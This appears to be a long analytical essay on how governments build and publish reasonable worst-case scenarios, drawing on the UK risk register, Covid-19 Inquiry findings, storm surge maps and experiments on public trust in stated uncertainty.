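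Experts from industry, universities, charities and government then review the owners' work. They look for missing information, uncertain judgements and inconsistent scores. Each score gets a confidence rating based on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions behind the score and outside events that might change it. Lines extending from the risk's dot on the matrix show the uncertainty.

Finally, planners take their assumptions from the finished scenario. These can specify who has to do what. UKHSA, the UK's public health agency, uses a similar method for its own influenza scenario. Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, told its readers to plan for the mass distribution of antiviral medicines through their surgeries, as well as through pharmacies and special clinics.

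### What the likelihood refers to

If a department gives a pandemic scenario a likelihood of 20%, it could mean that there is a 20% chance of a pandemic, and the scenario describes how bad one might be. Or it could mean that there is a 20% chance of a pandemic at least as bad as the scenario.

The difference can be large. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a pandemic within five years, and the scenario is at the 90th percentile of severity, so only one pandemic in ten would be worse. The chance of a pandemic at least that bad is

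0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02, or 2%.

On the register's scale, 20% scores 4 and 2% scores 3. The planners' beliefs about pandemics are the same in both cases.

The Cabinet Office's method requires an estimate of the chance of the scenario itself, and UKHSA's *Health Security Risk Assessment* follows the same rule. But the published pandemic figures are hard to reconcile with it. If the scenario with 840,000 deaths were at the 90th percentile of severity, a 5% chance of it would require a 50% chance of some pandemic within five years. A 10% chance of it would require a pandemic to be certain, and the published likelihood band goes up to 25%. So either the scenario is well below the 90th percentile of severity, or the band describes the chance of a pandemic of any severity.

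History suggests that the register's likelihood band describes the chance of any pandemic, not just one as severe as the scenario. There have been five widely recognised pandemics of respiratory disease since 1918, beginning in 1918, 1957, 1968, 2009 and 2020. At that rate, the chance of at least one in any five years is about 21%, which falls inside the band. The scenario would kill about one person in 80 in Britain, a larger share than any of the five did. The 1918 influenza killed around 228,000 people in Britain, or roughly one in 200.

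This comparison is not quite fair, because people took precautions in all five pandemics and the scenario assumes that they take none. But people will always react to a disease this deadly, so an unmitigated pandemic on this scale will almost never happen. The scenario's likelihood makes more sense as the chance of a disease that could do this much damage if nobody reacted.

Two official assessments from the summer of 2026 gave different likelihoods for a pandemic. GB News' *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat* reported that UKHSA put the chance of an influenza or coronavirus pandemic within five years above 25%. The register, published a month later, gave 5–25%. UKHSA's influenza scenario is about as severe as the register's, with more than half the population falling ill and 4% of those people needing hospital care. The figures alone don't show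 whether the two bodies disagree about the danger or are measuring different things.

A department could prevent this by writing down three numbers: the chance that the hazard occurs, the percentile of severity the scenario is meant to represent, and the resulting chance of something at least as bad. If the department cannot estimate the percentile, it should say so, because it then doesn't know the chance of the whole scenario either.

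### The storm surge map

The US National Hurricane Center first chooses the probability that its worst case will be exceeded, then calculates how severe that case has to be. When a hurricane threatens the coast, the Center publishes a map of possible flooding from storm surge, the seawater that a storm pushes ashore. At each place on the map, there is a 10% chance that the water will rise higher than the level shown. The Center describes these levels as a reasonable worst case.

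To make the map, forecasters start from their official forecast of the hurricane's path, strength, size and speed. A computer model then generates hundreds of slightly different storms, using the size of past forecast errors to set how much they vary. The model calculates the flooding from each storm and, for each location, picks the water level that only a tenth of the simulated outcomes exceed. The map uses colours to show where the water could be more than three, six or nine feet above the ground.

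The Center usually issues the first map when it announces a hurricane watch, about two days before dangerous winds are due, and updates it with each full forecast. As the storm approaches, forecasters become more certain of its path. The level shown for many places can then fall, even if the most likely path has not moved, because fewer of the simulated storms hit those places.

The 10% refers to flooding from a storm that already exists, so it doesn't measure how often hurricanes hit that coast. The map also doesn't show what any single storm would do. A hurricane that brings the worst flooding to one town will usually spare another farther along the coast, yet the map shows a severe level for both. For the same reason, the chance that the water exceeds the mapped level somewhere is higher than 10%.

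Under the cost-ratio rule, planning for a level with a 10% chance of being exceeded suits someone for whom being caught unprepared is nine times as bad as preparing unnecessarily. It is a sensible choice for most households. A nursing home manager might want a level with a 2% chance of being exceeded, because moving frail residents takes many hours.

Pandemic planners cannot copy the whole method. The Center has measured the errors in its forecasts for many storms, while they have five pandemics in just over a century to learn from, caused by different viruses in very different societies. Planners could still choose a percentile to aim at, even if they have to rely on expert judgement to decide what a pandemic at that percentile would look like. Reviewers could then argue about whether the scenario is severe enough for a one-in-ten case, rather than about what counts as "plausible", as they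 must now.

### Planning for one disease

Before Covid-19, British planners had separate entries in their risk register for pandemic influenza and new infectious diseases. In the 2017 register, they estimated that an influenza pandemic could make up to half the population ill and kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. They expected a new infectious disease to cause symptoms in several thousand people and kill up to 100.

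An internal assessment from that period, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) has released, explains the much lower figure. Officials had looked at SARS, MERS and Ebola, which had caused serious outbreaks abroad without spreading widely in Britain. They concluded that the worst likely outcome was a set of cases among returning travellers, their families and close contacts, and hospital staff.

Covid-19 killed more than 230,000 people in the UK. That number was well within the range the planners had considered for influenza, but the disease was caused by a coronavirus, like SARS and MERS. The planners had considered a coronavirus outbreak too, but not one this large. They had relied too heavily on precedent, since three outbreaks that happened to stay small were weak evidence about how large the next one could get.

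The Cabinet Office let influenza stand in for other diseases in its planning. Its reasoning was that any new airborne infection is likely to spread fast and be hard to stop early on, so a plan for influenza should largely work for other respiratory diseases. This was partly right, since extra mortuary space and plans for staff absence are useful whatever the virus. But the government had stockpiled influenza antivirals, which were no use against Covid-19, and had no system ready for large-scale testing and contact tracing.

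In July 2024 the Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, published the report on its first module, preparedness. It found that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic, and that officials had relied too much on a single scenario and on their view of how likely it was. They also had a warning from Exercise Alice, their February 2016 rehearsal of a MERS outbreak in England, in which participants raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing.

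A planner can check whether a plan depends too heavily on one scenario by changing one feature of the scenario and seeing which parts of the plan fail. For example, the disease might spread before people have symptoms, kill mostly children, or not respond to the drugs in the stockpile. If a single change makes half of the plan useless, the planner needs at least one more scenario.

### Treating the harm as unavoidable

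Hallett's report also found that planners had concentrated on coping with the effects of a disease and had neglected preventing its spread. The government's 2011 influenza strategy assumed that stopping a pandemic virus from spreading through the country would be impossible. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the Inquiry that the British approach had been to plan for the consequences of a disaster, such as the need for enough body bags and places to bury the dead, and called this completely wrong.

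An unmitigated scenario makes it easy to treat the death toll as a fixed quantity that mortuaries and hospitals must absorb. Planning for common consequences, such as mass casualties, has the same weakness. These consequences arise after the harm has begun, so a list of them leaves out work that would have prevented it.

Planners who estimate how many mortuary places they will need, but not how many daily tests or contact tracers, have taken the deaths for granted. They can correct this by running the scenario twice, with and without a response, because the unmitigated scenario alone doesn't show how many deaths a response would prevent. With UKHSA's coronavirus scenario, for example, they could estimate how many more people would die if vaccines took six months to arrive instead of three, and then judge how much it is worth spending to get them sooner.

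Including a response in the scenario is also risky, because planners may overestimate how well measures will work. A scenario with few deaths might reflect a mild disease or an optimistic view of the government's abilities. Readers can tell which only if the scenario lists each measure and its assumed effect.

### Fitting the scenario to the budget

"Reasonable" is supposed to describe how plausible a scenario is, but it can come to mean what the government can afford to prepare for. In a 2011 report on scientific advice in emergencies, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee was concerned that the need to keep spending on preparations reasonable was influencing the scenarios, when they should have shown the worst that might realistically happen.

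The department that writes a scenario is usually also responsible for the response, which gives it an incentive to understate the worst case. A more severe scenario exposes gaps in its own preparations and commits it to asking for money that it may not get. Even honest officials who have to choose between two plausible attack rates may find the manageable one more convincing.

Suppose a region can open 2,000 extra beds and its worst-case scenario needs 1,950. That might be a coincidence, but a reviewer should ask which figure came first and what evidence would have made the authors choose 3,000. If they can't describe any, the scenario's limit probably came from the budget.

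The Inquiry recommended that risk assessments take the country's capacity into account. Planners can do this without making the same mistake if they write the scenario first and compare it with capacity afterwards. If the scenario needs 3,000 beds and the region can open 2,000, ministers may legitimately decide that the other 1,000 cost too much, but the shortfall should stay in the records. If officials instead lower the scenario to 2,000 beds, ministers won't know that they are choosing to go without the other 1,000.

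### Scoring each emergency alone

The 2026 register scores 95 scenarios separately, although emergencies can overlap or cause one another. If ten unrelated scenarios each have a 10% chance of happening within five years, each looks unlikely on its own, but there is a 65% chance that at least one will happen and a 26% chance that two or more will. Even if two emergencies don't come in the same month, stockpiles may well be empty and staff exhausted when the second begins.

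The risk is higher still when one emergency makes another more likely. A national power cut would soon affect water, sewage, fuel and communications, so officials will underrate it if they score only its direct effects. If they also score the water failure as though it were unrelated, they will underrate the chance of facing both. The Inquiry criticised the pre-Covid assessments for paying too little attention to these domino effects and to long-term problems, such as poor health, that make an emergency worse for vulnerable people.

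In the 2026 edition, officials raised the water-supply risk to the top score for harm after further analysis found much larger effects on essential services than they had expected. The guide also advises companies to check how their plans would work if power and water failed together.

According to the guide, the register consists of 87 standalone risks and eight "linked scenarios". The linked scenarios seem to be alternative forms of a single hazard rather than emergencies that set each other off. In the matrix's numbering, five hazards appear in more than one version, such as flooding, which has separate versions for the sea, rivers and heavy rain. These five hazards have 13 entries between them, eight more than if each had only one, which matches the number of linked scenarios.

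### The Academy's remedies

In 2021, before the Inquiry began its hearings, the Cabinet Office asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the method behind its 2019 assessment. Joan Cordiner, an engineer at the University of Sheffield, led the work. The review made 13 recommendations, according to the Academy's *Academy comments on government response to COVID Inquiry module*. The University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review* (2023) says the review's findings contributed to the changes in the 2023 register.

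The Academy wanted planners to use several scenarios for a risk, so that they could explore what they were unsure about, and to study how risks affect each other. It also wanted decisions to depend more on how much harm an event would do and how well prepared the country was, and less on estimates of likelihood. Its other proposals included looking further ahead, updating the assessment more often and bringing in more outside challenge. The government has adopted some of these more fully than others:

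| Remedy | Position in the 2026 edition |
|---|---|
| Several scenarios for one risk | Five hazards have more than one version, but pandemics have only one |
| Study of how risks interact | Owners must show how chronic risks worsen sudden emergencies, but the matrix still plots each risk alone |
| A longer view | Five years for non-malicious risks, still two for malicious ones |
| More frequent updates | Officials reassess risks as circumstances change |
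| More outside challenge | Expert panels review the risks, and one of them considers effects on vulnerable people |
| More weight on preparedness | The government assesses preparedness, but the matrix shows only likelihood and harm |

The clearest change is in how officials update the assessments. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) was the first edition to draw on an assessment that officials revise more regularly. In a July 2026 progress report, the UK government (2026) said it was updating its risk assessments "dynamically". Faster updates help when the evidence changes, but they would not have corrected the influenza scenario, which officials kept for several editions because they were content with its basic assumptions.

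The Academy's advice about likelihood is harder to judge. Estimates for rare events are often poor, and a department can use a low score as an excuse to neglect a catastrophe. The Inquiry blamed this habit for part of the failure before Covid-19. But a planner who ignores likelihood has no way to choose between two terrible scenarios when there is money to prepare for only one. A rough estimate, with its uncertainty stated, is still useful for setting priorities, although planners can design the response without an estimate once a danger is on the list.

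The Inquiry called for bigger changes than the government had made by 2023 in response to the Academy's review. It recommended that the UK government and the devolved administrations stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios, assess a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk, and consider prevention, combinations of risks and the effects on vulnerable people. The government published its response in January 2025. That autumn it held Exercise Pegasus, a national rehearsal for a pandemic caused this time by an invented enterovirus rather than influenza.

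Keeping one scenario per risk has practical advantages. In its response to a House of Lords committee on risk planning, the UK government said its review had recognised the strengths of a single, consistent method for all the most serious risks. Officials can compare a flood with a terrorist attack only if they score both in the same way. Three versions of every entry would also give local emergency planners nearly 300 scenarios to read, and most would lead to similar preparations.

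The Cabinet Office's rule is to add a scenario where it would have substantially different effects or need significantly different planning, so planners do not need three versions of everything. Pandemics meet that test. DHSC's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* says that no two pandemics are identical, that a future one could spread by one or more routes, and that different groups may be worst affected each time. A mosquito-borne disease would require insect control and an airborne one would require masks and ventilation, but the strategy's headline figures for illness and death come from a respiratory pandemic.

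UKHSA has already written some of the missing scenarios, with separate ones for influenza and for a new coronavirus. If the Cabinet Office added them to the pandemic entry, each with its own likelihood, local planners could see from the register that the death toll depends partly on what they do.

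## How people respond to worst-case figures, ranges and admitted uncertainty

Officials with both a central estimate and a worst-case scenario often hesitate to publish them together. They may fear that people will focus on the worse figure, that admitting uncertainty will reduce public trust, or that a frank warning will cause panic. Researchers have tested how people react to figures and to admitted uncertainty, mostly in online surveys where participants read a few sentences and immediately answer questions. The evidence on panic comes largely from people who lived through disasters.

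### When people hear two estimates

Suppose one team of scientists estimates that living in a certain area gives 20 people in a million cancer, and an equally good team estimates 100. Someone with no reason to prefer either team should settle on about 60. Someone who gives the higher figure three-quarters of the weight will arrive at 80.

In a survey about environmental risks, Viscusi (1997, *Alarmist Decisions with Divergent Risk Information*) found that people learned from the information sensibly in many respects, but gave "inordinate weight" to the higher estimate when sources disagreed. They did this with both government and industry sources, so distrust of industry can't be the whole explanation.

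Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1991), in *Communication of Ambiguous Risk Information*, told 646 adults in Greensboro, North Carolina, about an area where two studies had given different estimates of the risk of disease, and asked what definite risk they would consider equivalent. The answers depended heavily on how uncertain the risk was. In a later paper, *Smoking Status and Public Responses to Ambiguous Scientific Risk Evidence*, the three again found that people leaned towards the higher figure, particularly when experts disagreed, though smokers did so less.

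These surveys can't fully separate what people believe from how careful they want to be. Someone choosing where to live may read the evidence correctly and think 60 is the best guess, but still treat the risk as 80 out of caution, because moving somewhere dangerous is worse than passing up somewhere safe.

The surveys also concerned rival estimates. People may find it easier to reconcile a central estimate and a reasonable worst case from the same department, because the two don't contradict each other. But if the department publishes only the central estimate and a critic then produces the worst case, it will sound to the public as if experts disagree. Viscusi and colleagues found that people leaned most strongly towards the higher estimate when experts disagreed.

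### Ranges and vague hedges

In 2018, scientists advising the European Food Safety Authority saw little empirical evidence for or against telling the public about uncertainty (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*). Larger experiments have since provided some of that evidence.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiments on communicating uncertainty, including four run online with 4,249 people. In one of the four, 1,122 participants read a short text about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only one figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the figure could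 be somewhat higher or lower.

People who saw only the figure rated their trust in it at an average of 4.52 on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.31 among those who saw the range, a difference small enough to be chance, and 3.51 among those who read the vague sentence. Trust in the people who wrote the report fell slightly with the vague sentence but did not fall with the range.

Kerr, van der Bles and others repeated the comparison early in the Covid-19 pandemic. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023) describes their survey of 10,519 people in 12 countries, who read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught the virus needed hospital care. Some also saw a range of 10% to 34%. A separate study asked 2,309 people in Britain about daily deaths. Half read an estimate for the past week, and half read a forecast of 591 deaths a day for the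 coming week, with a range of 371 to 1,081.

The table gives effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. An effect of −0.55 means that about 71% of people who saw only the figure trusted it more than the average person who also read the vague sentence. If the sentence made no difference, the share would be 50%.

| Subject | What people saw | Effect on trust in the number | Effect on trust in its source |
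|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday statistics, four experiments | Range | −0.15 | No clear effect |
| | Vague sentence | −0.55 | −0.21 |
| Covid-19 hospital care, 12 countries | Range | −0.11 | No clear effect |
| | Vague sentence | −0.19 | −0.09 |
| Covid-19 deaths, Britain | Range | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| | Vague sentence | −0.25 | No clear effect |

Giving a range reduces people's trust very little, while vaguely admitting uncertainty reduces it more. People mostly lose trust in the number, which is partly reasonable, because someone who learns that an estimate could be far off has good reason to rely on it less.

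In one experiment, van der Bles and colleagues told people about a fall in unemployment, with a central figure of 116,000 and a range from 17,000 to 215,000. Adding the range to the central figure didn't noticeably reduce trust in the number, but when people saw only the range, trust fell by about half a point on the seven-point scale. This fits Taylor's argument that a central bank shouldn't publish scenarios without a central view, though findings about unemployment figures may not apply to an energy crisis.

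People don't seem to pay much attention to how wide a range is. When the researchers halved or doubled the range around an unemployment figure, participants thought the figure about equally uncertain. Adding the word "estimated" didn't make the number seem any more uncertain. In the British study of Covid-19 deaths, even a range didn't do so, and it may have had little effect on trust partly because people hadn't taken it in.

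Van der Bles and colleagues also tested a range on the live BBC News website. In October 2019, 1,531 readers of an article on the labour market saw one of three versions of its opening figure, an unemployment rate of 3.9%. The version with a range of 3.7% to 4.1% made the figure seem slightly more uncertain but had no detectable effect on trust in the figure or in the statisticians. However, the readers chose to take part, and most already trusted the statisticians.

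Other researchers got less reassuring results. Kreps and Kriner tested reactions to Covid-19 projections in five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans. In *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (2020), they concluded that emphasising uncertainty could erode trust in some contexts. Kerr and colleagues describe one such finding, in which people who saw a range for future deaths instead of a single number expressed less trust in scientists generally. Some of the disagreement may arise because asking about scientists generally is different from asking about the people who produced a particular figure.

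People thought scientists agreed less about an outcome when a text called it "unlikely" than when it gave the outcome "a small probability", in eight experiments with 4,150 participants reported in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025). The risk register's label for a pandemic, "highly unlikely", might have the same effect, although the experiments were about climate and didn't measure whether anyone prepared.

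### Giving the best case with the worst

In *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (2019), Howe, MacInnis and others tested whether people react differently to a worst case when they also see the other end of the range. In 2013 they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,174 American adults about a forecast that the sea would rise about four feet in a century. One group read only that figure. Another also read that the rise could be as much as seven feet, and a third that it could be as little as one foot or as much as seven.

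The share of people with high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points higher among those who read both the best and the worst case than among those who read only the central figure, according to Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019). Adding the worst case alone did not raise trust. The researchers found the same pattern at different levels of education and among supporters of different parties. People who read both ends also considered sea-level rise a more serious problem, as Howe reports in *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*

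Half of the participants then read a passage about storm surge, which could make the damage worse in unpredictable ways. Among people who had read both ends of the range, the passage eliminated the gain. The share with high trust was 4.9 points below that of the group that had read only the central figure, a swing of nearly 13 points.

The results may mean that people accept uncertainty with limits and reject uncertainty without them, but the experiment can't rule out another explanation. The storm passage included an admission of ignorance, but it also described the ocean surging as high as 20 feet and suddenly flooding cities, as quoted by Giesbrecht in *Striking the Right Degree of Uncertainty for Communicating Global Warming Impacts*. People who had just read that seven feet was the worst case may have felt that the scientists were changing their story.

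The groups were also fairly small. About 196 people read each of the six versions of the text, so a difference of 7.9 points amounts to about 15 people. Another sample could easily produce a bigger or smaller gap.

Risk registers usually give people the worst case without the central figure, but none of the six versions did this. The researchers also did not attach likelihoods to the two ends. Giesbrecht notes earlier findings that people who receive both ends may jump to the best case. Van der Bles and colleagues also cite research in which people's views on climate change or gun laws influenced how they interpreted a range. It is therefore harder to predict which end an audience will focus on than Viscusi's results alone would suggest.

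Kerr and colleagues never found that adding uncertainty raised trust, but Howe and colleagues did. The studies differed in subject, time span and measure of trust, so their results may not conflict. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* cites such differences in method as a reason to test many messages side by side.

### Candour and cooperation

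An organisation usually wants people to do something as well as trust it, and the two aims can conflict. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) compared vague messages about a vaccine with messages that openly described its good or bad features. More than 13,000 people took part, half of them Danes and half Americans, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*.

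Openness about the vaccine's bad features made people less willing to accept it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to accept it, and it lowered their trust and increased their belief in conspiracy theories. An official who avoids bad news to keep cooperation high may therefore lose trust without gaining cooperation.

The experiments measured what people said just after reading a message, so they can't show whether the extra trust would have led the same people to accept a later vaccine. That possibility is the main practical argument for accepting a loss now. The experiments also don't support the view that candour has no drawbacks.

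Admitting uncertainty sometimes does little harm to trust. In April 2021, researchers randomly gave 2,928 British adults different messages about Covid-19 vaccines, according to The Communication Initiative, a development network. One message, adapted from the National Health Service website, was written to persuade. A more balanced version set out risks, benefits and the quality of the evidence. The Harvard School of Public Health reported that the balanced message did not reduce perceived trustworthiness, and slightly increased it among people with neutral or negative views of the vaccine.

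Those sceptical readers are often the ones an official most needs to reach. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about the vaccine. Almost 35% said communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about 61% of that group felt that key information was missing. But people sometimes misjudge why they hold an opinion, and a survey of hesitant people leaves out anyone the same messages persuaded.

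In Kreps and Kriner's experiments, alarming Covid-19 projections that left out the uncertainty raised support by 21% for using models to guide policy, as Lab News reported in *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science*. The gain came mainly from people with less scientific knowledge, and Kreps and Kriner warned that it might shrink or reverse if the projections later changed.

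Batteux and colleagues had participants read either a confident or an uncertain statement about how well a vaccine worked, then told them that it worked less well than the statement had suggested. Trust in the government representative generally fell, but it fell less among people who had read the uncertain statement, according to *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (2025). The uncertain statement had not necessarily reduced trust at the start.

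This is probably the best experimental argument for publishing a planning case early. Most studies measure trust once, before the speaker could be proved wrong, so they miss the point at which having admitted uncertainty is most useful. Even here, though, participants got the bad news only minutes later, in a survey, and none had made a real decision based on the first statement.

### Panic and the costs of warnings

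Sociologists have looked for panic in disasters since the middle of the twentieth century and have rarely found it. Quarantelli (1954), in *The Nature and Conditions of Panic*, defined panic as acute fear and a loss of self-control, followed by flight without regard for others. He thought people were prone to panic when they believed they might be trapped and felt powerless and alone. Reading at home about a possible pandemic produces few of these conditions, whereas a fire in a crowded building with one exit can produce all of them.

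Much of this research relies on accounts from survivors, who may remember their behaviour as better than it was. Quarantelli's definition of panic is also narrow. It excludes somebody who buys six weeks' worth of food after a government warning, though a shop manager with empty shelves may call that panic. Officials can reasonably plan for a rush on shops or telephone lines without expecting people to lose self-control.

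Lee Clarke, the sociologist who defended thinking about worst cases, and Chess observe in *Elites and Panic* (2008) that people almost always attribute panic to the general public. They argue that those in power may fear panic, cause it or panic themselves. An official who expects the public to panic has a reason to keep quiet, which can deprive people of information they need to protect themselves. Clarke and Chess argue from examples, including the anthrax attacks of 2001, and don't measure how often officials react this way.

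Even if a frightening warning doesn't cause panic, it might do harm by making people too fatalistic to act. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015) pooled studies covering more than 27,000 people and found that frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. The effect was larger when the messages told people that they could do something about the danger, and the paper found no conditions in which the messages backfired. Many of the studies concerned personal health, however, where people can usually do something. Households warned about a failure of the national power grid have fewer options.

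Anxiety is harder to rule out as a response. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, Holman, Garfin and Silver surveyed 4,675 Americans for *Media's role in broadcasting acute stress following the Boston Marathon bombings* (2014). People who had followed six or more hours of coverage a day in the week afterwards reported more acute stress than people who had been at or near the bombing, though anxious people may have followed more coverage. The finding concerns hours of coverage of a real attack, so it is a better argument against constant repetition than against publishing a figure once.

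The evidence for warning fatigue is stronger because it comes from deaths and injuries. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes in places where different shares of warnings had been false alarms. Expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher where that share was one standard deviation higher. They adjusted for other differences between the tornadoes but could not assign false alarms at random.

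A tornado warning is a forecast, and people learn to ignore forecasts that keep proving wrong. A reasonable worst case isn't wrong just because the disaster never comes, but people who took it for a forecast will count it as a false alarm. The risk of warning fatigue therefore depends partly on whether the public understood that the figure wasn't a forecast.

### Reactions to catastrophic AI scenarios

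Experiments on AI risk have so far tested alarming articles and headlines. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes opinions, and found little sign that it does. To check that a single sitting could change opinions at all, they also gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. One passage compared AI's potential power with that of nuclear weapons.

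Afterwards the participants viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and trusted safety testing less. The evidence that their views on society had changed was very strong. The Bayes factor was about 147,000, meaning that their answers were about 147,000 times more likely if their views had changed than if they had not. It does not measure how large the change was. The result was inconclusive for views on whether humans might lose control of AI, although one might expect such articles to affect those views most.

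Some of the apparent change on safety testing could come from the questions themselves, because Hou and colleagues asked different ones before and after the reading, always in the same order. They asked the same question about society both times. The participants answered immediately after the reading, and people who take paid online surveys are not typical of the population.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they showed news headlines to 10,800 people in three experiments. Headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophic risks but did not reduce concern about immediate ones, which already worried people more. So a developer has little reason to fear that discussing the worst case will make the public forget about bias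 or misinformation.

Neither study varied the stated probability of a disaster, so they can't show whether people would react differently to a developer that put the chance at 1% than to one that put it at 10%. The studies also can't show whether people would understand that a company can prepare for a dangerous ability without believing that its model has it.

### Using the results in a public statement

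An organisation can publish a central figure with a numerical range and expect to lose little or no public trust. This finding has the most support, with evidence from several large samples, a dozen countries and a live news site. The evidence for including the best case as well as the worst comes mainly from one American survey, but doing so adds only a few words. Saying only that the figure is uncertain is worse than giving a range, because it reduces trust in the number without indicating how far off it might be.

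The evidence is too mixed for the writer to promise colleagues that candour will make the public more trusting or more cooperative. Trust rose in some experiments and did not change in others, and Petersen and colleagues found that trust rose while acceptance fell. A better argument for candour is that an organisation which has admitted what could go wrong is in a stronger position if it does go wrong.

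There is least evidence about how people respond to a worst case meant for planning. Most of the ranges in these experiments were modest, with an upper end less than twice the central figure for both sea level and British deaths, whereas the invented hospital's worst winters need nearly ten times as many beds as its median winter. None of the researchers gave people a central estimate and a reasonable worst case, explained that the second was for planning, and then asked them what the government expected to happen. An organisation could run this test cheaply with a few hundred people before it publishes.

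Survey participants also read under different conditions from people in an emergency. They read one calm paragraph to the end, without distraction. In a real outbreak, people hear a figure several times a day, often from headlines that leave out the range and from politicians who dispute it. They may have a sick parent and a decision to make by the evening. Kerr and colleagues came closer than most to these conditions by surveying people during a pandemic about that pandemic, but their participants only had to rate a number. A trust rating on a seven-point scale is weak evidence of whether the same people would have stayed at home because of that number.

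## Deciding what to publish and how to word it

Nobody has tested how the public reacts to a central estimate printed beside a planning case, but officials still have to decide what to publish. They can give the central estimate alone, the worst case alone, both with their likelihoods, or the whole range of outcomes. They can also say nothing.

### Publishing one figure

Publishing only a central estimate is enough when the likely outcomes are close together, or when an error does about as much harm in either direction. It fails for dangers with unlikely but much worse outcomes, because people don't learn about the outcomes they most need to prepare for. It also lets a critic be the one to reveal the planning case, and Viscusi's surveys suggest that many people would then believe the critic.

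Hospitals and water companies can learn from a worst case alone how much they may have to cope with, but other readers have nothing to compare it with and may mistake it for a forecast, as many people did with RCP8.5. The UK risk register comes close to publishing only a worst case. For a pandemic, it gives a severe scenario and a likelihood, but no estimate of how many people one would probably kill.

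Japan's government has published a worst case for an earthquake in the Nankai Trough, off the country's Pacific coast, since 2012. That year, an expert panel estimated that up to 323,000 people could die. In March 2025, a new panel lowered the figure to 298,000. The new panel assumed an earthquake of about magnitude 9 on a winter night, with few people leaving immediately for high ground.

News reports often put the death toll next to the official probability of an earthquake within 30 years, which at the time was about 80%. That probability covered any Nankai earthquake of roughly magnitude 8 to 9, and the largest of these are much rarer. Someone who concludes that there is an 80% chance of 298,000 deaths has combined figures for two different events. In September 2025 the government's earthquake committee replaced the 80% with two estimates from different methods, 60% to more than 90% and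 20% to 50%, and advised people to prepare for the higher one.

Publishing the toll lets people measure progress against it. In 2014 the government set out to cut estimated deaths by about 80% within ten years. The 2025 estimate was only 8% lower than the old one, partly because better terrain data had enlarged the area expected to flood. The panel also estimated that tsunami deaths would fall by more than half if most people left immediately, which gives residents a good reason to practise evacuating.

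### Publishing two

The Bank of England publishes its forecasts and its worst cases separately. In February 2025 it forecast that the British economy would grow by about 0.75% that year. A month later it published the scenario for its stress test, which checks whether the largest banks would survive a severe recession. In that scenario, which the Bank stated was not a forecast, the economy shrinks by 5%, house prices fall by 28% and unemployment reaches 8.5%. In December the Bank reported that all seven banks it had tested could withstand this scenario.

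This arrangement seems to cause little confusion, probably because the Bank runs the tests regularly and uses them to judge the banks, not to predict the economy. The Bank had more trouble in November 2018, when it published scenarios for Britain leaving the European Union without a deal. In the worst of them, the economy shrank by 8% and house prices fell by 30%. The Bank said again that these were not forecasts, but it gave no likelihoods, and politicians who favoured leaving accused it of scaremongering. Britain was due to leave only four months later, and most readers wanted to know what would happen to them.

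Under rules the EPA issued in 1996, American chemical plants that hold large amounts of certain dangerous substances must also report two cases, a worst-case release and a more likely "alternative" release. For the worst case, the company assumes that the tank or pipe holding the most fails in weather that keeps the gas concentrated. It may allow for a wall around the tank, because a wall works by itself, but it may include sprinklers and shut-off valves only in the alternative case. It then counts everyone who lives within reach of the gas in any direction. A real cloud would drift one way, so the total is larger than the number of people a single accident could harm.

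The EPA had planned to put the reports online. The FBI objected that this would help terrorists choose targets, and in August 1999 Congress restricted access to the worst-case sections. Under the rules that followed, people could read them on paper in federal reading rooms and take notes, but not make copies. They could look up ten plants a month, plus any near their home or work. Congress still required companies to give their neighbours a summary.

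In 2000, a Justice Department study found that putting the reports online would increase the risk of an attack, while an EPA study found that publicity would encourage companies to make their plants safer. The compromise was reasonable because residents could still find out about nearby plants, but anyone looking for the deadliest of some 15,000 plants would have trouble identifying it. It also made it hard for journalists and researchers to compare companies.

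### Publishing the whole range, or nothing

A full range is most useful when readers have different needs. A nursing home manager who needs the 98th percentile can find it on a chart of the whole distribution, but not in a statement that gives only the median and the 90th percentile. The publisher has to state what share of outcomes the range covers, because "between 500 and 4,000 beds" could cover half of the possible outcomes or nearly all of them.

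Van der Bles and colleagues found that readers pay little attention to how wide a range is. Ranges can also overstate what analysts know. When nobody can defend a probability for a danger, describing a few scenarios would be more honest than publishing a smooth chart of percentiles.

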